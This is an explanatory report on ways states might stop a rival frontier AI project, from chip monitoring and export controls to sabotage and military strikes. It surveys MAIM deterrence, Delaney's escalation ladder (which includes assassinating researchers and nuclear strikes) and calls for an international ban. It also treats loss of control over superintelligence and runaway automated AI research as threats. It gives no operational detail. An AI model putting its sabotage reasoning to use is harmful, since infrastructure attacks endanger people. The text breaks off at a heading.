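# Options for stopping a rival AI project, from monitoring to sabotage and military strikes

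## What a frontier AI project needs, and how measures against it are ordered

A frontier AI project is an effort to build a system at least as capable as the best AI of the day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, run such projects. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built either one well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. It might also lose control of the system. Other states would bear the consequences in both cases, so policy researchers have begun to ask how one state could stop another's project.

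Proposals for stopping a rival AI project range from counting its chips to missile strikes. Some writers want states to deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. Others want an international ban, with force as the last resort against a state that breaks it. A third group would slow the rival by withholding technology and prepare to intervene if that fails, while a fourth considers attacks on AI projects too dangerous to base a policy on. The disagreement is partly political, but much of it is about what a project needs and how quickly it could replace what it lost.

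### What a project consumes

The largest item a frontier AI project needs is compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs a model. Most of it comes from specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). A training run uses tens of thousands of them for weeks or months and produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, uses a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of grid power. A one-gigawatt data center costs close to forty billion dollars.

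A single model costs far less than the machines that produce it, because a training run uses them for only part of their life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest runs will pass one billion dollars by 2027. Spoiling a run wastes some of the owner's machine time, while destroying the cluster costs the owner billions and means waiting for new chips and a new building.

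Training costs have also risen faster than hardware costs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while total training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Part of the gap comes from research staff, who take a growing share of the budget. The rest comes from training runs, whose length has increased about 1.4-fold a year. A longer run can also be interrupted over a longer period.

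A frontier AI project that loses its main data center cannot simply move into the nearest ordinary one, because it needs too much electricity and cooling. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), in which researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory model qualitatively how states compete over AI, estimates the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier data centers in the United States and China. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives some of the figures. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and the one that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, about 295. A standard rack holds 32 processors, so a cluster of 100,000 would fill more than 3,000 racks. Any rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centers cannot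 house such racks without being rebuilt.

Power stations, substations and cooling plant have lead times of years, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, which also lists research staff and good training data among the hard constraints. The same measure can affect one country much more than another because their shortages differ. China is short of chips, but The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, points out that it produces about half of the world's AI researchers and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together. An American project can get chips more easily but may wait years for a grid connection.

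A frontier AI project needs researchers, who are scarce everywhere. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found AI research concentrated in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that researchers account for a quarter to a half of development cost, compared with half to two-thirds for chips. Satellites cannot count researchers, and much of what they know has never been written down, so a strike on an empty building would leave that knowledge intact.

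Data and software differ from the other inputs because they can spread at almost no cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that fair pay for the people who wrote the training text would be by far the largest item in the budget. Developers mostly do not pay it, so a project can collect text cheaply and keep copies in several places, although high-quality text is running short.

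Better software can even stand in for missing chips. In written testimony for a US congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan described how the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each word to the others) that needs less computation and memory. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, adopted it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines raw processing power and the efficiency of algorithms into a single measure called effective compute. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip a project already owns, while better hardware helps only with chips it has yet to buy. A project can therefore still increase its effective compute through software after a state cuts off its supply of new chips.

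### Why the finished model is a different target

*GATE* treats training as a fixed cost that yields "non-rival" weights, meaning that one person's use of them takes nothing away from another's. Once training ends, the owner can copy the weights to other sites, but each new data center needs its own chips, electrical transformers and grid capacity.

The effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on its timing. During a training run, the project relies on a few buildings, and damage to them sets it back. After the run, destroying the buildings destroys the machines but not the model, provided that the owner kept a copy elsewhere. The attack would still limit the model's use, because running a model (inference) takes compute every time, and a state with the weights but no data centers can do so only on a small scale.

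A laggard can also copy from the leader. A thief who takes the weights gets the product of the training run without paying for it. A developer can also copy without stealing weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of someone else's. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close behind the American frontier because of "distillation attacks" and evasion of export controls. The company competes with those developers and wants stricter rules, so its account is not neutral, but the mechanism it describes follows directly from the low cost of copying.

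### The rungs

Strategists rank hostile or coercive acts by severity on an escalation ladder, an image that the American nuclear theorist Herman Kahn made famous in the 1960s. A threshold is a line between rungs that both sides recognize, such as the one between cyber and physical attack. The ladder for measures against an AI project has seven rungs if it begins with the peaceful ones.

| Rung | What it acts on | Does the target have to consent? | Reversible? | Attributable? | Likely to kill? |
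|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Knowledge of a project's chips, power use and training runs | For inspections, yes; for satellites and spying, no | Yes | Inspections are open; spies try to stay hidden | No |
| Hardware limits (features of a chip or its firmware that report or restrict its use) | Chips already in the project's hands | Partly: a buyer accepts them with the chip, a state that makes its own chips has to agree | Usually, if the party that set the limit can lift it | Yes | No |
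| Refusal of chips and cloud access | The supply of new chips and of rented compute | No | Yes, though not the time lost | Yes, usually as published law | No |
| Covert sabotage | Training runs, data, equipment, supply chains | No | Partly: a project can repeat a run but has to replace broken equipment | Poorly, by design | Seldom, but accidents can kill |
| Overt cyberattack | Networks, and the controls for power and cooling | No | Often | Yes, if the attacker claims it or means it to be recognized | Seldom, unless it spreads to hospitals or the grid |
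| Kinetic attack (missiles, drones, bombs) | Buildings, chips, power plants | No | No: the owner has to rebuild | Usually | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | The state behind the project, its forces and its economy | No | No | Yes | Yes, on a large scale |

Only the first two rungs require the target's consent. Inspectors must be invited, and chips with built-in limits need a buyer who will accept them or a government that will require them at home. Refusing to supply chips is unusual because it coerces the rival without touching anything the rival owns. The refusing state withholds its own goods, or those of companies under its jurisdiction, and most governments treat that as lawful in peacetime even when they resent it.

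Attribution has its own column because a government's response to an attack depends on whom it blames. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. They favored "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. The scenario involved an attack by AI agents, not one on an AI project, but a government that found its training run corrupted would face the same uncertainty about who did it. Help Net Security notes that cyber intrusions and supply chain interference leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. This lowers the attacker's risk of retaliation, but it also makes the attack less effective as a warning, because a rival that mistakes the damage for an accident has no reason to change course.

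The rungs are less distinct than they look in a table. A small explosion that nobody claims is both sabotage, because it is secret, and a kinetic attack, because it does physical damage. Cyber operations can also break machinery, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges. A single campaign might use several rungs at once, such as denying the rival chips for years while intelligence services target its sites.

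### Three published orderings

The best-known escalation ladder for AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals meet any bid for unilateral AI dominance with sabotage. Their ladder rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attack to broader hostilities. They emphasize the thresholds between these steps. Each side must be able to tell which threshold the other has crossed for deterrence to work.

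Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a finer division of the violent end. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, imagines China acting against an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and lists six steps in ascending severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. unattributed sabotage of data centers
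3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear detonations at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States

He expects the steps to become much less likely from first to last. The third is the only one aimed at staff, an input the others would mostly not affect. It also fits poorly in an ordering by method, because a killing can be as secret as cutting a cable, but few governments would place the two side by side.

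Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the third ordering in August 2026. His report, *Superpowers and AGI*, is set in a world where AGI is imminent or already exists. He lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic options for keeping China from getting there first. Among the hostile options, he places physical infiltration alongside cyberattack, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* separates hidden damage from open damage. He judges that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*) because states already accept them to some degree as normal practice short of war (reported in Bulgarian in Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*). Bombing is his "final option" (quoted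 in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*) and would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

All three news articles make the report sound more definite than it is. Stokes recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, but does not advise a strike. The report also does not predict that AGI will arrive.

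The first two ladders start later than the seven rungs do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin with espionage, which corresponds to monitoring without the rival's consent, and then move to sabotage. Delaney begins with an attack. Neither ladder includes inspections, limits built into chips or refusal of cloud access, although both works discuss some cooperative measures elsewhere. Delaney, for example, wants more research into how states could verify an agreement. In a note he also mentions sanctions and export controls, as pressure "not directly related to AI". That description is reasonable for his scenario, in which China acts against the United States, because China sells the United States no frontier chips that it could withhold. It would be wrong in the reverse case, since American chip controls are aimed directly at Chinese AI.

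Stokes starts lower on the ladder, with diplomacy, and several of his other recommendations are also peaceful. He wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and ensure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. But he also sees a second use for espionage. He wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, though a stolen copy would not stop China from using the original.

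The Maryland and Sandia researchers' model divides the ways of degrading a rival's AI into direct kinetic action and indirect effects, without ranking them. The indirect effects include economic coercion, diplomacy and information campaigns. An adversary could, for instance, amplify local anger about the water and electricity that data centers use, a measure that none of the three ladders includes.

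### Deterrence, denial and prevention

Measures on the same rung can serve different purposes. In deterrence, one state threatens another with consequences that would outweigh the benefits of taking a certain step. The policy succeeds if the other state never takes that step and the threat is never carried out. MAIM, for example, is meant to use the prospect of sabotage to keep states from racing at all.

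Denial withholds or destroys what a project needs, and it does not depend on what the project's owner intends or fears. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, leave a Chinese developer with fewer chips than it wants even if it has no fear of the US government.

Military lawyers and strategists distinguish a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, from a preemptive attack, which responds to an imminent threat. Stokes raises the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centers before China develops AGI. These would be preventive, because the system the attacker feared would not exist yet and might never exist.

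A single act can fall under all three headings. If one state corrupts another's training run after threatening to do so, it is carrying out a deterrent threat that failed. It is also denying the project the results of that run, and the act is preventive if the danger was still years away. The label matters because deterrence succeeds when the threat never has to be carried out, while denial succeeds only if it withholds something from the project.

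### Severity and effect are separate scales

The ladder ranks measures by how much they coerce, how many people they may kill and how likely they are to start a war. A measure on a higher rung does not necessarily hold a project back for longer. In this report, a halt keeps a project from its goal for as long as the measure is kept up, while a delay only postpones the date when the project reaches it.

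A measure's severity can be a poor guide to the delay it causes. Delaney counts an attack on American AI development as successful if it delays that development by at least six months. Even the most extreme measure on his ladder, a nuclear pulse over a continent, would only delay development, he claims by years, and it could start a nuclear war. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies closed the gaps in export controls and stopped distillation, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Anthropic is right, they would gain more time without killing anyone than Delaney requires of a cyberattack or a missile strike.

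It may not be right. The Cipher Brief's article claims that the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite strict controls. Anthropic would answer that the controls leaked. Neither side's figure shows how much the controls delayed Chinese developers, because a lead and a delay are different quantities. A lead is the gap between two projects on a given date, while a delay is the gap between a project and where it would have been without the measure, which nobody can observe. Chinese developers could be close behind the leaders today and still be a year behind where unlimited chips would have put them.

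A measure's place on the ladder also doesn't determine whether it halts a project or only delays it. A single strike, however destructive, can only delay a project, because the owner begins to rebuild afterward. To halt the project, the attacker would have to keep striking and risk a wider war each time. An inspected agreement, near the bottom of the ladder, could in principle halt a project for decades without the use of force, but only as long as each side can satisfy itself that the other is complying.

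## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction want rival states to deter each other from starting the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, so that no state has to carry out an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's survival is at risk when a rival approaches superintelligence, whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The threatened state's leaders can therefore want the project stopped without knowing which outcome is likelier.

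Rival states also have the means to stop the project. Its data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this view, wrecking a project costs far less than building one. The leaders of a state considering such a project can follow the same reasoning, expect to lose it before it succeeds, and decide not to start.

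The argument depends on a small lead becoming a large one. Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a project could leap ahead through "intelligence recursion", their name for AI research and development that runs without human researchers. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that acquires 100,000 artificial ones, each working at a hundred times human speed. A month's lead would then amount to more than eight years of work, provided that experiments, which need chips and time, could keep pace with the researchers.

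Hendrycks does not expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage. He thinks the superpowers would cooperate to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, because such weapons threaten them both. AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers would be more likely to provoke sabotage, because it would weaken one superpower's nuclear deterrent to the other's benefit.

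### What exists already and what the authors want

Delaney separates two claims that critics of MAIM have often treated as one. The descriptive claim is that no state will build superintelligence alone, because rivals will threaten or attack any project that tries. The normative claim is that states should preserve this standoff because it offers the safest likely route to superintelligence. A reader can accept either claim without accepting the other.

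Hendrycks and his co-authors make both claims, but they vary on whether the descriptive one applies now or in the future. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default. Their TIME article presenting the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says the world "may soon enter" such a dynamic. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China was discussing anything of the kind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys possible international arrangements for AI, says only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default".

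AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, but it is harder to find a state threatening to carry it out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the United States' lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a "significant gap". The strategy it recommends would also undermine MAIM, because it would commit Washington to penalties, such as sanctions, for anyone who sabotages American AI. The United States may also have little to deter. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

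Past examples of sabotage are easier to find than examples of deterrence by sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In all three cases, the stronger side attacked a project already under way, and the target could not respond in kind. These cases show that states will sabotage a weapons program they fear, but they give little reason to think that the prospect of sabotage keeps a state from starting one, and North Korea has nuclear weapons today.

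The normative claim rests on a comparison with the alternatives. The main one in American debate when the paper came out was a Manhattan Project for AI, in which the United States would build superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks calls this extremely escalatory and also impractical, because satellites would spot the data center and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He and his co-authors say they are not advocating attacks. They expect states to have a motive to attack anyway, and want to channel that motive in a way that is less likely to end in war.

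*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that mutual deterrence also has the advantage of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow its opponent while going faster itself. Slower development leaves more time to learn how to control the systems.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks says he chose the acronym largely to allude to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which either superpower would be destroyed if it launched a nuclear attack on the other. Both standoffs depend on shared vulnerabilities, but they differ in almost every other way.

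| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other's cities, forces and survival | The other's AI project, and ideally nothing else |
| When the blow falls | After the other side attacks | Before the other side's project succeeds |
| What makes the threat believable | Weapons that would survive a first strike | Continuing ability to see and disable the project |
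| What would undermine it | A missile shield, or a strike that destroys the whole arsenal | Concealed or hardened data centers, or a breakthrough too sudden to answer |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, for as long as the weapons exist | Some years without a bid for superintelligence |

MAD grew out of the secure second strike, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as the assurance that a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that waited for a rival to finish a superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with. Deterrence under MAIM therefore depends on access to the unfinished project, just as deterrence under MAD depends on missiles that survive an attack. Each side must be able to reach the other's data centers at any time, and each must know that the other can.

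A game-theoretic model of the AGI race, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows how much the second strike contributes. In its nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that costs *I* to mount. With probability *π* the strike disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth *V*, and otherwise it brings a disaster that costs *D*. The strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

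*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

A worse disaster raises this threshold, and so does a retaliatory force that is harder to destroy, because it lowers *π*. But in the model's AGI race, *D* does not affect the threshold. Holding back does not make a state safer, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway, so even a very high cost of disaster gives neither side a reason to wait.

MAIM would change that by giving the state that holds back a way to stop its rival. The nuclear formula then roughly fits the AI case, if *π* is the chance that a project escapes sabotage and *D* is what its owner loses if it doesn't. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a bid costs 10 and that sabotage destroys a further 40. With a one-in-two chance of escape, the bid is worth making if the prize is worth more than 60. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize has to exceed 460. If the loss were on a nuclear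 scale, say 10,000, the prize would have to exceed 10,000 even with a one-in-two chance of escape.

Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is quite uncertain, because the penalty would be so terrible. Losing a data center is a mild penalty compared with the prize of world dominance, so deterrence by sabotage requires either that sabotage nearly always succeed or that the state threaten something its rival values more than the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors do include broader hostilities at the top of their escalation ladder, but a state that relies on that step is threatening war.

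Hendrycks and Khoja find most objections based on the nuclear comparison unhelpful. They write that MAD has worked even though reality has often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM has the more modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They describe MAIM as preemption and liken it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the newsletter of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, calls it "preventive sabotage." "Preventive" fits better unless states wait until a recursion has begun, which would leave them much less time.

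### The upkeep of the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the standoff would stay stable on its own. Their first recommendation is that governments declare their escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival recognizes a cyberattack on a training run as a limited act rather than the start of a war.

They also want states to develop better cyber options against data centers and the power plants beside them. A government that could disable a project only with missiles would have to choose between a grave attack and no attack. Hendrycks told Frazier that kinetic strikes would be "pretty needless" as long as cheaper methods worked. In TIME, he and his co-authors also call for closer surveillance of rival projects, since a state has to find a project before it can disable it.

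Placing data centers far from cities borrows from the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which the superpowers came to aim their weapons at military bases rather than cities. A rival could attack a remote data center and kill few people. But if the data center shared a power plant with a city, an attack on the plant would black out homes and hospitals. Remote data centers would therefore need a separate power supply, which might be hard to arrange for projects that already wait years for a grid connection.

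The advice against hardening is the least intuitive, because a government would normally want its most valuable laboratories to be as secure as possible. During the Cold War, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses because a state that felt safe behind a shield might be tempted to strike first. A data center that no rival could reach would have a similar effect, and rivals might attack it during construction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they call a dangerously unstable situation.

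Hendrycks also doubts that American companies could protect themselves from a superpower even if they tried. More than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading laboratories are Chinese nationals, he says, and Beijing could put pressure on their families. If the companies excluded them, or required everyone to have a security clearance, they would lose much of their workforce. Good enough security would take many years. He prefers deliberate openness like that of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. But a company would then have to remain open to the best intelligence services while keeping out criminals and terrorists, because denying them dangerous AI is part of the same strategy.

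Inspection would let states distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service that runs on the same chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted data center inspections. The threat of sabotage gives a data center's owner a reason to accept these checks, because a rival that cannot tell what the data center is doing may disable it as a precaution.

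Chip security supports deterrence by keeping the number of actors small. Deterrence works on governments that want to survive and can judge how much an attack would harm them, but a terrorist group may not meet either condition. The TIME article proposes treating AI chips "more like uranium", with records of where they go, built-in limits on their use and federal power to shut down smuggling routes. Hendrycks expects American and Chinese interests to coincide on this point.

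The last item is a joint off-switch, a shared mechanism that could shut down AI projects without an attack. Its value would depend on who could use it. If every party had to agree, the owner of the suspect project could refuse. If any party could act alone, a rival could shut down a government's most important industry, so each government would want assurance that the rival's own projects would stop at the same time.

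MAIM would hold projects back for as long as each side could see and sabotage the other's, but Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last forever or propose a permanent ban. They foresee states building superintelligence by agreement, through a slow recursion under multilateral supervision. States would begin it only once they judged the risk of losing control to be low and had agreed on how to share the benefits, which Hendrycks places "much later on".

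Delaney notes that a government that preferred the standoff would leave its projects somewhat exposed, draw Chinese attention to the dangers of racing and prepare plans for limited attacks. If it preferred to race, it would instead harden its data centers, spread training over many sites and commit itself to severe retaliation against sabotage. It would also try to convince China that the United States had no plans to crush it. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the control problem without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

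### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates the probability that the descriptive claim is true by breaking it into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the same reasoning would apply to other pairs of countries.

Delaney's first premise, which he gives a 70% probability, is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. In its favor, Chinese intelligence can follow American projects closely, and Delaney expects a takeoff over months or years, slow enough for Beijing to notice. Against it, influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even a superintelligence might fail to neutralize China's nuclear weapons, and dozens of surviving warheads would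 be enough to keep China a great power. Rendall and his co-authors report that the political scientist James Fearon takes a similar view and expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces. They add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis. The premise concerns what Beijing believes, so it could hold even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

The second premise, to which Delaney gives a 60% probability, is that if China expects to be disempowered, it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months. States go to great lengths to preserve their sovereignty, and a dominant United States couldn't reliably be held to promises it made before the breakthrough. But China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up quickly using stolen model weights.

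Delaney also assigns a 60% probability to his third premise, that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by accepting limits on its own projects. But American leaders might think China is bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, or they might see backing down as weakness.

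The product of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.252, or about 25%. Changing one premise at a time moves the result as follows.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Delaney's own figures | 25% |
| China is certain to expect disempowerment | 36% |
| China is certain to act if it expects disempowerment | 42% |
| The United States is certain to yield | 42% |
| The chance that China expects disempowerment falls to 35% | 13% |
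| The chance that the United States yields falls to 20% | 8% |

Raising any one of Delaney's three probabilities to 100% would not raise the combined probability above one half, so a defender of the descriptive claim has to be more confident than Delaney in at least two of the premises. If all three premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79% for the combined probability to reach one half.

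In practice, a change in one premise would change others. Delaney observes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose Washington publicly committed to severe retaliation and its chance of yielding fell to 30% as a result. With the other figures unchanged, the total would be about 13%. If the commitment also cut the chance of Chinese action to 40%, the total would fall to about 8%.

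The 25% also doesn't measure MAIM's purpose well. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a delay of that length. Taken literally, his first two figures give a 42% chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay, and 25% is the chance that they do and the United States then gives way. Neither figure covers the outcome that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want, in which the United States foresees the attacks and never makes the bid. Delaney recognizes that possibility, but his second premise requires China to attack. An estimate that included successful deterrence could be higher.

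It would still leave largely open how long the standoff would last. Delaney thinks that depends on verification. If neither side can be confident that the other is complying, both have a reason to defect first.

### Deterrence without certainty

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics by defining deterrence more broadly, as shaping other people's perception of risk to influence their behavior. On that definition, a threat can work even if the target does not know exactly what would trigger it, who would carry it out or whether it would succeed.

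Supporters of this kind of deterrence argue that a threat can work even if it doesn't specify exactly what would trigger it. Their main example is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Supporters add that legal terms such as "reasonable" constrain behavior even though nobody has defined them precisely. The power grid example is weak evidence. China may have left the grid alone because it had nothing to gain from a blackout in peacetime, whereas a government close to superintelligence would have a great deal to gain by continuing.

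Critics object that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Its proponents propose recursion as one such line and expect states to clarify others through continuing talks. If talks fail, a state can use an early, limited act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far. Critics also object that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough. Proponents reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

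Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. That is plausible for a company or government deciding whether to invest in a project that someone will probably wreck. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that early sabotage can serve as a message, because if no one claims the sabotage, the victim does not know whose line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with.

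Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments can prepare without first being convinced about superintelligence. Intelligence services routinely spy on rival technology, and military cyber commands develop ways to disrupt it. This supports the claim that the capability will exist, but political leaders would decide whether to use it against another nuclear power, and they would need far more persuading. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

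Researchers at RAND, among others, have argued that a determined state might race despite the threat, since it would lose as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful. The racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for recursion. And if it fortified its data centers, refused inspection and ignored repeated sabotage, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

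Hendrycks and Khoja do not spell out those steps, and they doubt that any state would keep racing despite such a response. If one did, deterrence would have failed, and its rivals would have to stop the project by force or accept the result.

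## The case for an international ban enforced by force as a last resort

Supporters of an international ban think no one should build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control it and a failure in one country could kill people in all the others. The best-known statement of this view is an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in TIME in 2023. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exception for militaries. He also called for immediate agreements between countries to keep the banned work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

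Critics often quote Yudkowsky on airstrikes but omit the international agreement the strikes would enforce. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that opponents say he called for bombing, or even nuking, data centers in general. He had described a conventional strike by states, after diplomacy had failed, to protect a ban that was already working.

Even in context, the proposal is not mild. The TIME article said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice quoted the lines about international agreements but still objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures might cause.

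Yudkowsky says he mentioned force because some treaties go unenforced and this one would have to be enforced. He compares it to the force behind tax law, which people can avoid because it is predictable. The ban would also have to apply everywhere. He argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips that company would have bought, and that closing 5% of AI research would only delay the same catastrophe slightly. He uses this argument against private violence, but it also counts against a state sabotaging a single rival project.

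### What deterrence would need

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), researcher David Abecassis examines MAIM, the main alternative to a ban. The essay gives his own views, not the institute's. He agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but he doubts that threatening sabotage would keep the rival from trying. Drawing on earlier studies of deterrence, he lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet and applies them to MAIM.

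| Condition | Abecassis's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Not met: a model trained for ordinary programming may also be able to do AI research |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Not met: developers themselves cannot predict what a new model will be able to do |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | Not met: progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack |
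| It is believably able to carry out the threat | Doubtful: sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it |
| It is believably willing to do so | Doubtful for open attacks, though an escalation ladder may help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Not met by delay alone, if the prize is world dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: leaders may dislike risk, or may gamble out of fear |

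Abecassis considers the red line the main problem. Hendrycks expected an intelligence recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks it might go faster. Even if it takes months, a state that waits until a rival has deployed automated researchers is reacting as late as it can. He also finds the plan circular, because its proponents want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

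Hendrycks and Khoja later replied that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. This addresses the third condition better than the second, because a vague threat may make a rival cautious, but the state that made it still has to detect when the rival goes ahead.

The doubts about sabotage matter just as much for whether MAIM could halt a project. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

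He proposes moving the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A foreign government can observe a factory or a large building far more easily than the abilities of an unreleased model, and it would have more time to respond. However, the threat would hold up advanced AI in general, including uses that nobody considers dangerous.

The United States and China have already built data centers that such a line would forbid, so neither can simply announce it and threaten the other. They would first have to agree on what happens to the existing chips.

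### The draft agreement

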